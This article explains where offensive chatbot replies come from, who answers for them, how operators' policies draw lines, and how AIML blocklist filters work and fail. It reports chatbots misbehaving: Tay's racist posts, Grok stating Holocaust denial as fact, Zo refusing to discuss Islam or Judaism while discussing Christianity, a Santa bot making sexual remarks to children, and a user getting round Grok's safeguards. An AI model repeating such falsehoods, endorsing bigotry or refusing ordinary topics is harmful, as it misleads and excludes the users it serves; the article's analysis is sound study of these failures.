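# Offensive and discriminatory output from chatbots: how it is filtered and who answers for text that users wrote

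## Where a chatbot's words come from

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. Joseph Weizenbaum built one of the earliest, ELIZA, at MIT in the 1960s, using a couple of hundred stored rules. Most of today's chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how a piece of writing is likely to continue. Both kinds, and several in between, can produce racist, obscene or unlawful sentences. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in March 2016 after it spent its first day on Twitter posting racist and antisemitic messages. A decade later, prosecutors in Paris are investigating posts about Auschwitz by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

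An offensive sentence from a chatbot doesn't by itself show where it came from. The operator (the person or company that runs the chatbot and offers it to the public) may have written it. A user may have put it there for other users to find. Or a language model may have just generated it, in which case no person wrote it. The source determines which filters can work, and it matters a good deal when a court or regulator asks who is responsible.

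### Four routes to a reply

The question "What do you think of [a named ethnic group]?" is innocent in itself, and nearly every chatbot has some reply to it. Who wrote that reply depends on the chatbot.

A scripted reply is one written in advance by a person called the botmaster, who writes and edits the bot's replies and often operates it too. ALICE, a bot from 1995, compares the user's sentence with its stored patterns and returns the reply paired with the one that fits. Wallace, in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, counts roughly 41,000 such pairs. A pattern can contain a wildcard, which matches any words, so a botmaster who has never thought about a particular ethnic group may still have written a reply to "what do you think of" followed by that group's name. The reply will probably be bland. Wallace, who takes politicians as his model, wants these default replies to show an understanding of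 the question without offending anyone. The botmaster wrote everything in a scripted reply except any words it copies from the user. If the user typed a slur that the wildcard matched, the bot can repeat it inside a sentence that the botmaster wrote in good faith.

Some chatbots reply with text that other users have taught them. SimSimi, which dates from 2002, stores pairs of questions and answers that anyone may add, and replies with an answer that somebody has paired with the user's question. According to its app-store description, tens of millions of people have taught it, by hand, every word it returns. Users can also teach a chatbot without meaning to. Cleverbot, online since 2008, searches its past conversations for the user's sentence and returns what an earlier user typed in response. The trade site Game Developer calls the result "a contradictory mash-up of random human chat". When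 a user asks either bot about an ethnic group, the answer is a stranger's opinion, which may be friendly or vicious and which the operator may never have read.

On services that host user-made characters, of which Character.AI is the best known, the company supplies the language model and the user describes the character. The user provides a name, a description, a greeting and some sample conversations, and the model composes replies to match. The answer to a question about an ethnic group therefore depends on the character. A kindly schoolteacher will answer kindly, while a faithfully drawn nineteenth-century slave trader will answer as a slave trader would, unless a filter blocks the reply. The model writes that reply, but the user's description makes it likely.

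A language model alone composes a generated reply, at the moment the user asks. The model receives a system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the operator) and the conversation so far. It then builds the reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities learned in training. Grok works this way. The same question can get different answers on different days. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) trace part of the danger to the training text. Developers train conversational models on huge collections of online talk from sites such as Twitter and Reddit, and the models can reproduce and even amplify the contempt for particular groups in that text. Dinan and colleagues add that the design of the model can also make an existing bias worse, so the data is not solely to blame.

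Developers influence a chatbot's generated replies indirectly. In 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot designed to steer away from offensive remarks. *Meta's AI chatbot hates Mark Zuckerberg*, in The Conversation, reports that when a researcher invited it to agree that black people are inferior to white people, it replied, "Sorry, I don't know about that. What do you do to relax?" AutoCounterspeech, a system that argues back, answered the same prompt with "There is no evidence that black people are inferior to whites." The researcher thought the first reply feeble because it left the racism unchallenged. Both replies result from decisions about how the systems should behave, but nobody wrote either one in the way that a person writes a SimSimi answer.

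### Who may have to answer for the reply

Up to six parties can be involved in a chatbot's reply: the operator, the botmaster, the platform that carries the bot or hosts its characters, the developer of the language model, the user who taught the bot the reply, and the user who requested it. One company may fill several of these roles, and few bots involve all six.

Hand-written bots have the shortest chain of people behind their words. Steve Worswick, the botmaster of Kuki (also known as Mitsuku), created the bot and still leads its development. He works for its operator, ICONIQ, which owns and markets it. According to ICONIQ's *About Kuki's Design and Technical Implementation*, Kuki can remember what a user tells it and use it with that user, but a human supervisor must approve it before Kuki uses it with anyone else. A person can still write or approve a bad reply, so ICONIQ goes too far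 in claiming that this method makes Kuki impervious to toxicity. But when Kuki gives the public a bad reply, somebody at the company usually wrote it or let it through.

With language models, more parties may have to answer for a chatbot's words. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, and users reach it through his social network, X. The French authorities have pursued both the developer and the platform. *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (Vidalon, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the prosecutor asked investigating judges to place X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation, along with Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of X. Formal investigation comes well before any trial, so the request shows whom the prosecutor considers worth pursuing, not who is liable.

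Responsibility is harder to assign when users teach a bot what to say. Tay added its conversations to the database from which it drew its replies, and people from the forum 4chan exploited a weakness in the program to fill that database with racist talk, as Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor recount in *Let's Talk About Race*. One can blame the people who did it, Microsoft for making it possible, or both. SimSimi's makers lean towards blaming the users who teach it. In their app-store description, they say that someone must have taught the bot its inappropriate replies, and they promise action against the accounts behind content that users report. How far a company can shift responsibility to its users depends on hosting protection, the legal rules that shield a service, fully or conditionally, from liability for content that others supplied.

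Soon after the Tay affair, the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) considered who is responsible for what a machine learns, and judged the problem less urgent for a social media chatbot than for an educational tool or an autonomous weapon. That view was reasonable in 2016, but it is harder to defend now that a social media chatbot is part of a criminal case against the companies and executives behind it.

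The user's position is different again, since some replies exist only because the user asked for them. In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, accusing the user of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The lawsuit concerns images, but the same reasoning applies to text. Someone who spends an hour coaxing a racist speech out of a chatbot and then publishes it has done more to bring it about than someone who gets an offensive answer to a plain question.

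### Profane, offensive, discriminatory, illegal

Complaints about chatbots tend to confuse four different problems, one of which is profanity. A sentence is profane if it contains certain words, whatever it means and whoever hears it, so profanity is the easiest of the four for a program to find.

Whether speech is offensive depends on the audience. Dinan and colleagues use "offensive" as an umbrella term for toxic language, hate speech and abuse, and they stress that the judgement is subjective and ought to respect the norms of the community concerned. In one of their examples, which contains no bad language, an experimental chatbot called Alana read out a newspaper article reporting that Santa Claus is definitely dead. An adult would not mind this, but a parent with a five-year-old in the room might well complain.

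Discriminatory speech demeans people, or recommends treating them worse, because of their race, religion, sex or another legally protected trait. It can be polite, as in "They are charming people, but I would never let one handle money." Hate speech is the severe form, which attacks people for such a trait or incites hatred against them. Its legal definition varies by country. Most talk about race is not discriminatory. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that it includes talk about history, dialect, music and books, and that racist talk is only a part of it. A chatbot that avoids race altogether to be safe will also turn away a user who wants to discuss her family's past.

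A sentence that is harmless on its own, such as "I agree with you!", can become harmful when a chatbot says it in reply to a hateful remark. Dinan and colleagues call this the yea-sayer effect and associate it with ELIZA, which reflected users' own phrases back to them without understanding them.

Whether speech is illegal depends on the country, and even a polite sentence can be a crime in some places. Grok's post about Auschwitz is the clearest example. Writing in French, the bot falsely stated that the gas chambers there were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass murder. The post read like a technical note and contained no insults or swear words. Corbet (2026), in *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*, notes that such language has long been associated with Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France. Grok later posted that its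 earlier reply was wrong and pointed to the evidence that Zyklon B killed more than a million people in the Auschwitz gas chambers, but prosecutors still widened their investigation of X. In the United States, the First Amendment protects a person who makes the same claim.

Conversely, almost any profanity filter would block "My printer is a piece of shit," even though the sentence demeans no one. A few countries punish swearing itself, but the sentence is lawful nearly everywhere else.

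### Filters and their mistakes

An operator can use an input filter to check what the user writes and an output filter to check what the bot is about to send. Either may rely on a blocklist of forbidden words or phrases, or on a classifier, a program trained to score how likely a text is to be offensive. When a filter flags a message, the bot may refuse, warn the user or change the subject. Dinan and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the same classifier checks both the user's messages and the bot's replies, and a fixed sentence replaces any reply it marks as offensive. A chatbot's refusal can therefore be a scripted reply written by a person, even when a language model generated its other replies.

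Every filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an acceptable text that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. Reducing one usually increases the other. Schlesinger and colleagues give the example of wordfilter, a public blocklist for Twitter bots, which discards a post if it contains a listed string of letters, even inside a longer word. The first four letters of "Pakistan" are a slur against people from that country, so the filter discards any post that names the country. Its creator, Kazemi, is willing to lose "Pakistan" and "homogenous" to avoid false negatives. Schlesinger and colleagues reply that such a list makes an entire country and its diaspora invisible. They have a point, since a bot behind this filter cannot name Pakistanis even to say something kind about them. A list of slurs would also miss Grok's sentence about typhus,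 because that sentence contains no slurs.

A classifier can take the whole sentence into account, which helps with cases like these, but the operator still has to choose the score above which it blocks a message. This choice is hard because most messages are harmless. Take an invented example in which one message in a thousand is hateful, and a classifier catches 95% of the hateful messages but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would block 95 of the 100 hateful ones and 1,998 acceptable ones, so about 95% of the messages it blocked would be false positives. A higher threshold would block fewer acceptable messages but let more hateful ones through.

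## What the written rules forbid and where they draw the line

A filter enforces someone's judgment about what is unacceptable, and most large operators publish their rules. Some devote a few words to hate, others several pages with examples. They all forbid using a chatbot to harass or threaten people, but they differ on how to treat quotations, fictional characters and jokes.

### What the companies wrote

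OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has one set of rules for its customers and another for its models. The customer rules, *Usage policies* (2026), have been in force since November 20, 2026. They forbid "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", but contain no clause on hate speech. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a racist joke to read alone probably breaks none of these rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had the same wording, and the latest revision dealt with other matters, such as the use of OpenAI's models to train rival ones.

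ChatGPT should still refuse to write the joke. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, bars them from generating hateful content that targets protected groups. OpenAI lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by "etc." Hateful content includes slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanizes.

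OpenAI also ranks its rules by how easily users and operators can override them. The model avoids swearing by default, but a user can lift that rule implicitly, for example by asking it to talk like a realistic pirate. Gratuitous abuse of an individual requires an explicit request. No user, operator or system prompt can lift the ban on hateful content. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

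Anthropic, the maker of Claude, applies one *Usage Policy* to everyone who sends text to its models, including people who reach them through another company's product. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy forbids users to incite, facilitate or promote hateful behavior, and to engage in or promote discrimination based on a protected attribute. Its examples include caste and national origin, which OpenAI does not name. This clause bans no particular word and instead restricts what users do with the text, so a linguistics essay can include a slur without inciting hatred.

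Microsoft's code of conduct for developers who use its Bot Framework, a set of tools for building chatbots, is undated and much thinner. It bars developers from building or publishing a bot with the intent to "defame, abuse, harass, stalk, threaten" or otherwise violate people's legal rights. Developers must also give users a way to report abuse, and Microsoft may cut off a bot that breaks the code. The code does not mention hate speech. Intent is a weak test for a chatbot. Tay would have passed it, because nobody at Microsoft meant Tay to insult anyone. Microsoft's *Policies* set a broader rule for its consumer services, where the content rules apply whether a user or a generative AI application created the content.

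JanitorAI, a site where people write characters for others to chat with, has detailed rules about bigotry. Its *Hate And Discrimination* policy, last edited on June 18, 2026, treats a character's "coding", roughly what the author writes to define it, differently from the rest of the site. JanitorAI forbids discriminatory content and slurs in profiles, comments, tags and titles, even as a joke. Inside the coding, an author may include discrimination if it is invented (orcs who despise elves) or serves the story, but must label a character that centers on it with tags and warnings. JanitorAI still bans racial stereotypes, racial fetishes and bigoted characters made for a laugh, such as a "racist uncle".

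### Quoting and endorsing

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A man who shouts a slur at his neighbor uses it, while a dictionary entry explaining its origin only mentions it. A blocklist treats both cases the same way because the letters are the same.

Some uses of slurs are also harmless or even beneficial. Schlesinger and colleagues quote the writer Gloria Naylor on a word that white people used to degrade black people. Naylor recalls that black people in her grandmother's living room took the word over and "rendered it impotent", though nobody there imagined it would vanish from white people's minds. JanitorAI allows for this by letting characters use slurs for their own minority group, as when a gay character uses an anti-gay word. But users invent their characters' identities, so anyone can get this permission by creating a character who belongs to the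 group. A straight teenager, for example, can create a gay character and have it use the word.

A harder case is a pupil who asks a history tutoring chatbot for an example of Nazi propaganda. OpenAI considers a similar request, in which a user wants a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, along with an explanation of why such language is harmful. In the approved reply, the model quotes a line about Jews from a 1930s leaflet, labels it as extremist propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. In the rejected reply, the model quotes the same line, attributes it to historical materials from the 1930s and adds that it was a common slogan at the time. Both replies quote the line and date it, but OpenAI also requires the model to criticize it.

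This doesn't disadvantage the pupil, but it might disadvantage her teacher if she wants five slogans with dates and no commentary so that the class can work out how they operate. OpenAI allows hateful material in "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts", and the lesson could reasonably count as one if the teacher described it to the model. But the model cannot verify her description, and someone who wants slogans for a poster could give the same one.

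Anthropic's wording is more lenient toward the tutor, because quoting a leaflet in class does not promote anything. JanitorAI's rules would not allow the tutor at all. Its *Real Life Tragedies*, also last edited on June 18, 2026, prohibits content that mentions Nazis or involves the Holocaust "in any capacity".

OpenAI lets the model translate, summarize or classify sensitive text that a user supplies, such as a leaflet a teacher pastes in, even if the model would refuse to write that text itself. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so translating it adds little risk. The model may not fill in missing parts. Without some exception like this, content moderators could not use a chatbot to sort hateful posts.

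The difference between reporting a view and endorsing it is harder to judge, because a writer can fake either one. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to the terrorist group ISIS. The model describes ISIS as brutal, says it does not share the group's views, and then writes the pamphlet. OpenAI rightly counts this as a violation despite the disclaimer, since a recruiter would cut off the first paragraph. Grok's post about Auschwitz praised nobody, but it still endorsed a lie by stating it as fact.

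Attribution is a better guide than tone to where the line falls. When a user asks for all the reasons Christians should be put into camps, OpenAI wants the model to refuse and to offer, among other things, the history of religious persecution. Yet a historian who asks what reasons past persecutors gave would receive much the same list the first user asked for, with the persecutors' names attached. Readers can use the names to see whose claims these are and judge them, but the names are easy to delete.

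### Villains, uncles and real people

A novelist may need a campaign speech for a fascist politician. The speech has to be persuasive, or readers won't believe that the crowd would cheer. But the same text is also fascist propaganda, and anyone can copy it out of the novel.

None of the companies has a clear rule for bigoted characters in fiction. OpenAI permits depictions of hateful content that do not endorse it, but the contexts it lists are critical, analytical and educational, whereas its rule on erotica and gore includes artistic contexts. A story that exposes a villain's cruelty can count as critical, but one in which a charming bigot prospers to the end fits less well. Anthropic expressly exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its rule against impersonating people, but not from its rule against hate. Novelists therefore have to rely on the ordinary meaning of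 "promote", and on most readings inventing a bigot does not promote his opinions.

JanitorAI gives novelists the most explicit permission. A character may be prejudiced and may even use slurs, provided the story explores the prejudice without glamorizing it. The site is much stricter about real history. It bans historic groups founded on racial hatred, such as the Ku Klux Klan, and it allows stories about slavery among imaginary beings but not ones that draw on real slave trades. The nineteenth-century slave trader could not appear there, however accurate the portrayal. JanitorAI justifies the restriction by saying that the subject is sensitive and has real-world effects. That is a decent reason to forbid entertainment built on real victims, but stories about imaginary beings don't help a writer who is trying to understand how ordinary people came to own other people.

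The rules are stricter when the target is a real person. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who taunts a boy at school for being gay wants more ideas. The model should refuse and offer jokes that put nobody down. But OpenAI treats it as a mistake to refuse a short, balding professor who asks for jokes at his own expense, since he has consented and height and hair are not protected traits. Consent alone would not be enough. If a Jewish comedian asked for equally savage insults about his own religion, the ban that no user can lift would apply.

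OpenAI illustrates the same line with two requests for an advertisement seeking a roommate in Brooklyn. The model should write the ad that excludes parents, but when asked for one that says "no white people", it should write the ad without the racial exclusion. The second request is discriminatory even though it contains no slur or unkind adjective.

Unlike a villain in a novel, who insults other characters, a chatbot villain insults the person reading. The same bigoted character may therefore be a plot device to one user and a personal attack to another. JanitorAI appears to recognize this, since it bars characters hard-coded to reject or demean transgender or cisgender people, or people of a certain sexuality, and places the ban in a passage about content that offends other users. It is unclear how the ban fits with the site's tolerance for prejudiced characters.

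JanitorAI does not explain why it bans the racist uncle, but a likely reason is that a joke character like him entertains only through his racism. The same man would have a narrative purpose in a story where his niece introduces her fiancé at a family dinner. The two descriptions might be almost identical, so a moderator would have to guess why the author wrote them. The ban also covers satire, including an uncle written to make racists look like fools. Still, people have always excused racist talk as a joke, and moderators would hear that excuse constantly if the platform accepted it. The ban is crude, but moderators can apply it without deciding what is funny.

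### Refusing the whole subject

An operator can avoid most of these judgements by making the bot refuse a subject altogether. JanitorAI comes close to this with the Second World War. It allows characters based on Napoleon, Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, but no portrayal of a real dictator, even a critical one, and no scenario that consists only of fighting Nazis, partly because such scenarios may lead the language model to produce objectionable text. It does accept some stories set away from the battlefield, but concedes that it has to assess each one individually because blanket rules are not sufficient for this period.

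Microsoft tried the approach on Zo, a general conversational bot with the manner of a teenager, which it released on the messaging app Kik in December 2016, nine months after Tay. According to press reports collected in Mind Matters' *The New Politically Correct Chatbot Was Worse?*, Microsoft programmed Zo to ignore politics and religion. Zo nevertheless told BuzzFeed News that the Qur'an was "very violent" and gave an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden. Microsoft replied that it had corrected the errors. The Qur'an had come up in a conversation about healthcare, which shows a weakness in blocking by subject. Checking a user's question for religious words doesn't stop the bot from bringing up religion in its answer.

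Zo also handled refusals badly. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who tested it for more than a year for Quartz, complained that at the mention of a sensitive subject it "transforms into a judgmental little brat", as Mind Matters reports. Zo refused to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether the mention was friendly, hostile or neutral, but it would talk about Christianity. The precaution against discriminatory remarks was therefore itself discriminatory, since Muslims and Jews could not chat about their faiths as Christians could. No output filter would have caught this, because each refusal was inoffensive when read alone. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

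Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, use a conversation they had with the chatbot Zo in September 2017 to illustrate their case against having bots avoid the topic of race. They argue that racism does not reside in particular words, so removing those words does not remove it. A bot that avoids race also cannot help a parent preparing to talk with a child about being a person of color in their hometown. The filter was supposed to protect the people who have such conversations most often.

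Schlesinger and colleagues argue that if developers never ask whose speech and cultural references a database contains, it will consist mostly of white people's. They therefore recommend that developers, instead of banning race as a topic, deliberately collect many kinds of conversation about it, in many languages, and train chatbots on them. These would include conversations in which someone takes up a racist remark with the person who made it. This would take money and labor, which they think the technology industry has in abundance. A bot that often talks about race will also sometimes do it badly, which is a risk that a topic ban is meant to avoid.

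Operators have reasonable grounds for keeping a bot silent on sensitive topics. Microsoft (2018) advises developers that a bot built to take pizza orders should stay away from race, gender, religion and politics. Customers see the bot as the company's representative, so if they lose trust in the bot, they may also lose trust in the company. Microsoft's training course *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* teaches developers to filter both sides of the conversation broadly at first, adjust the filters with experience, and avoid controversial topics as far as they can. An offensive reply can also harm the company more than a refusal does. Few customers want a pizza company's opinion on immigration, and most of those the bot brushes off simply leave, whereas one offensive reply can make the news the same day.

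This reasoning holds up for a bot with one narrow job, but it is much weaker for a companion like Zo, which was meant to talk about whatever the user had in mind. For general assistants, OpenAI has moved some way towards the position of Schlesinger and colleagues, at least in its written rules. Under those rules, its model should answer a factual question about ISIS and agree to write a paragraph against conversion therapy, the discredited attempt to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. OpenAI marks a flat refusal to write the paragraph as a violation.

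Even a pizza company's chatbot will get customers who ask whether the pepperoni is halal. A filter that looks for religious terms will flag the question as a forbidden subject. If the bot then refuses to answer, the company avoids an argument about religion but denies a Muslim customer information about her food.

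## Filtering in hand-written knowledge bases

In a hand-written bot, a filter like the pizza company's is made of patterns and replies, like the rest of the bot. The botmaster writes a pattern that contains the forbidden word and pairs it with a reply that scolds the user or changes the subject. Wallace designed AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language) to write ALICE, and botmasters have since used it for many other bots, including Kuki. AIML is simple enough that a person can trace by hand why a filter caught one sentence and missed another.

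### How AIML chooses a reply

AIML's basic unit is the category, which pairs a pattern (what the user might type) with a template (how the bot should answer). The interpreter, the program that runs the bot, removes punctuation from the user's sentence, ignores capitalization and looks for a matching pattern. In the original version of AIML, patterns contain only words and the wildcards "\*" and "\_", each standing for one or more words.

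A template can be plain text, or it can use a tag called srai to redirect the input to another category. Wallace redirects "hi", "howdy" and "hola" to the category for "hello", for instance, so that he has to write the greeting only once. He also gives a set of four categories, borrowed from ELIZA, that responds to the word "mother" anywhere in a sentence. If a made-up word, "blorp", stands for the word that the botmaster wants to block, the same design works as a filter:

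```
<category>
  <pattern>BLORP</pattern>
  <template>Please don't use that word with me.</template>
</category>

<category>
  <pattern>_ BLORP</pattern>
  <template><srai>BLORP</srai></template>
</category>

<category>
  <pattern>BLORP _</pattern>
  <template><srai>BLORP</srai></template>
</category>

<category>
  <pattern>_ BLORP *</pattern>
  <template><srai>BLORP</srai></template>
</category>
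```

The first category matches "blorp" on its own and contains the only reply. The other three match it at the end, at the beginning and in the middle of a longer sentence, and redirect to the first. The botmaster needs all four because a wildcard must match at least one word, so "\_ BLORP" does not match "blorp" alone.

The two wildcards differ only in priority. The interpreter reads the sentence from left to right, and at each word it tries "\_" first, then the exact word, then "\*". Suppose the bot also has a friendly reply for "HELLO \*", and a user types "Hello, you blorp." The interpreter tries "\_" before "hello", finds that "\_ BLORP" matches, and returns a rebuke. If the botmaster had written "\* BLORP" instead, the interpreter would have matched the exact word "hello" first, then matched "you blorp" to the wildcard after it, and returned the friendly reply.

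Not every interpreter follows this order. In the Chatbots.org forum thread *Rank between pattern*, a newcomer with almost exactly these two patterns (and a real swear word) asked why the bot always scolded. A moderator guessed that the newcomer's interpreter favored wildcards at the start of a pattern, and added that another interpreter, Program O, would score the two patterns equally and pick one at random. A filter that always works on one interpreter may therefore work only half the time on another.

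The drawback of top priority is that the forbidden word determines the reply, whatever else the sentence contains. Paphus Solutions' *What's new in AIML 2.0* (2015) advises botmasters to avoid high-priority wildcards in general, since they can block other patterns, but accepts them for profanity filters. Zo was not an AIML bot, but its trigger words had the same effect. According to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the journalist added "for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had "no interest in chatting about religion".

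### Four categories for every word

In March 2011, a botmaster asked in the Chatbots.org thread *Badwords list* for a shorter way to detect a bad word than writing four categories. The botmaster later noticed that a filter for "dog" would miss "dogs" and "doggy", so covering all three forms would take twelve categories. Steve Worswick, Kuki's botmaster, confirmed that every word needed its own four categories.

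A list of 500 words therefore takes 2,000 categories if each word has one form. If each has three, it takes 6,000, about a seventh of the size of ALICE. Some lists are much longer. In *Objectionable words listing*, Cyber Bot Master Mark asked the makers of SitePal, a chatbot service, how to load more than 10,000 objectionable words and phrases into a bot for a business website. At four categories each, they would have taken more than 40,000 categories, about as many as ALICE needed for its entire conversation.

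One remedy is to change the user's words before the interpreter looks for a pattern. AIML interpreters already do some preprocessing, such as expanding contractions and correcting common spelling mistakes. In the 2011 thread, a contributor addressed as Richard, apparently Wallace himself, suggested replacing every listed word with the single keyword BADWORD, so that four categories cover the whole list. However, Pandorabots, a company that hosts AIML bots, kept these substitutions in one file for its entire server, and at the time only customers with dedicated hosting could access it.

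The second remedy changed the language. Wallace (2014), in *AIML 2.0 Working Draft*, introduced two wildcards, "#" and "^", that match zero or more words. Since "#" may match nothing at all, the single pattern "# BLORP #" does the work of all four categories, and it has the highest priority of any wildcard. The other new wildcard, "^", gives way to an exact word, so a filter built on it would lose to "HELLO \*". Wallace's draft also lets a pattern refer to a set, a named list that the botmaster keeps apart from the categories. One category can then cover any number of words:

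```
<category>
  <pattern># <set>badwords</set> #</pattern>
  <template>Please don't use that word with me.</template>
</category>
```

The savings are large:

| Method | 500 words, one form each | 500 words, three forms each |
|---|---|---|
| AIML 1, four categories per form | 2,000 categories | 6,000 categories |
| AIML 1 with preprocessing | 500 substitutions, 4 categories | 1,500 substitutions, 4 categories |
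| AIML 2 with "#" | 500 categories | 1,500 categories |
| AIML 2 with "#" and a set | 500 list entries, 1 category | 1,500 list entries, 1 category |

The botmaster still has to think of all 1,500 forms. With a single keyword or set, the bot gives the same reply to a mild swear word as to a racial slur, so a botmaster who wants to treat them differently must keep separate lists.

### Warnings, strikes and bans

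When a message matches the filter, the bot can deflect, as BlenderBot 3 later did when it asked a user about relaxing, or it can threaten the user. MessengerPeople's *Badword handling*, a help page for a commercial chatbot builder, suggests the reply "I heard that! Behave, or I'll have to block you!"

Threats work better if the bot counts how often each user triggers the filter. AIML can store a value for each user, such as a name or an age, and choose a reply based on it. A botmaster can therefore make the filter add a strike at every match, answering the first with a mild request and the third with a final warning. AIML has no tag for addition, so Wallace's example of counting looks up the next number in a table.

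Banning a user usually requires software outside standard AIML. One contributor to *Badwords list* wrote a file, profanity.aiml, that warned users twice about bad language or hate speech, then redirected them to Google and blocked their user ID and internet address for 24 hours. The file relied on custom tags, and the contributor doubted it would work with most other chatbot programs.

Worswick tried several ways of handling abuse of Mitsuku, as Kuki was then called. *When users get mean, these chatbots sass back* (Dimitropoulos, 2020) reports that around 30% of what users typed contained abuse, swearing or sex talk. At first the bot answered patiently, which only encouraged the bullies. Worswick then gave users five warnings, each with a siren, before banning them for a few days. This calmed them down, but visits to the site and advertising revenue fell. Finally he wrote insults for the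 bot to use in reply. When a user called Mitsuku ugly, it replied, "Your face would make an onion cry." Worswick found that abusers became friendlier, and people shared the exchanges on internet forums.

The evidence for this result is Worswick's own account, and the operator of a site that depends on visitors has good reason to prefer jokes to bans. Such jokes suit a filter that is nearly always right, because when it makes a mistake, the bot insults someone who did nothing wrong. Five strikes given in error are also enough to ban an innocent user, and blocking an internet address can shut out a whole school.

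### Innocent words and polite bigotry

AIML patterns match whole words, so a filter for the slur inside "Pakistan" does not block the country's name. Filters that match parts of words can block harmless words, an error moderators call the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. IFTAS, a nonprofit that advises moderators, gives the example of a filter that turns "assistance" into "\*\*\*istance".

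But whole-word matching also makes an AIML filter miss "dogs". Kazemi (2013), in *New npm package for bot-makers*, chose to let his blocklist, wordfilter, block some harmless words because people constantly invent compound slang and he could not keep up. The list follows his rule that his bots should say nothing he would not say himself. He does not object to scatological words, so wordfilter would pass the complaint about the printer.

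Preprocessing can bring the Scunthorpe problem back into AIML. The AIML interpreter pyaiml21 appears to replace listed strings even when they occur inside longer words. If a botmaster lists a short slur, the interpreter may garble an innocent word that contains it, and the bot will no longer recognize the word. If the botmaster has also put spaces around the replacement keyword, the keyword becomes a separate word and the bot will scold the user.

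Some slurs are also ordinary words. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, includes innocent homonyms of slurs and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. A word list treats these uses the same as abuse. In AIML 2, the botmaster can write exceptions with a marker that gives an exact word priority over wildcards, but has to foresee each one. *HateCheck* also covers misspellings. AIML treats a misspelled slur as a new word, so the filter misses it until the botmaster adds it, which takes four more categories in AIML 1.

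Word lists can't catch polite bigotry, such as the remark about charming people who should never handle money. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes a test of this weakness in AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. The researchers took 110 offensive messages without slurs that AutoMod had let through, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. Both versions were hostile, but the experiment showed that AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hate and took little account of context. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that several commercial classifiers also have trouble detecting implied hatred.

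A bot still has to answer the sentences that its filter misses. If nothing more specific fits, ALICE uses a category whose pattern is a lone "\*" and picks a line at random to steer the conversation back to familiar ground. Wallace prints a list of thirteen such lines, including "I like the way you talk." A bigoted remark that matched no other pattern would get that compliment in reply one time in thirteen. Wallace presumably meant another line, "What are you wearing?", as small talk, but he also estimated that about half of ALICE's users were under 18.

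### When the bot repeats the user

Templates that copy the user's words are riskier, because the botmaster cannot know what the finished sentence will be. *Artificial Intelligence Markup Language* (Marietto, Aguiar and colleagues, 2013) teaches beginners a category with the pattern "I LIKE \*", to which the bot replies that it likes the same thing. This works for video games, but if a user types "I like restaurants that turn away foreigners," the bot will answer, "I like restaurants that turn away foreigners too." In this simple example of the yea-sayer effect, the bot endorses discrimination even though no word in the exchange belongs on a blocklist.

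ALICE has many templates of this kind. One handles knock-knock jokes by repeating whatever name the user gives, followed by "who?" A high-priority filter keeps listed words out of these templates but lets everything else in. In AIML 2, a botmaster can reduce the risk by replacing the wildcard with a set. Wallace's example matches "I like" followed by a color from a list, and if the user names blue, the bot replies that blue is a nice color. The bot can then repeat only words that the botmaster has approved, but it has no specific reply about anything else the user likes.

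In December 2007 Microsoft found that a chatbot's reply meant to deflect sexual remarks could itself be obscene. The company ran an automated Santa Claus for children on its messaging service. A reader told The Register, a technology site, that Santa had brought up oral sex while chatting with his underage nieces about pizza. One of the site's writers then repeatedly invited Santa to eat pizza. *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa* (Mintz, 2007) reports that Santa eventually replied "It's fun to talk about oral sex" and asked to chat about something else. Somebody had apparently written this line to deflect sexual remarks, and the innocent words "Eat it" had triggered it.

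Consumerist's *Microsoft Releases Dirty Santa Chatbot On Unsuspecting Children!* quotes the same conversation, in which the writer calls Santa a dirty bastard and Santa answers, "I think you’re dirty bastard." The missing "a" suggests that the script had pasted the user's words into a stock sentence. Adam Sohn, a Microsoft spokesman, told Mintz that some of the service's more playful bots "may repeat certain things back". He also unfairly blamed the lewd remark on someone pushing the program to misbehave, when two children had been talking about pizza.

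Sohn said Microsoft had not known the language was in Santa's code and did not suspect an employee of playing a prank. According to CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List*, the company removed the language from the script, was still not satisfied, and discontinued Santa. The script contained the remark about oral sex in full, so someone reading it would have caught the remark, as would an output filter with even a short blocklist.

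### Scripted replies in 2025 and 2026

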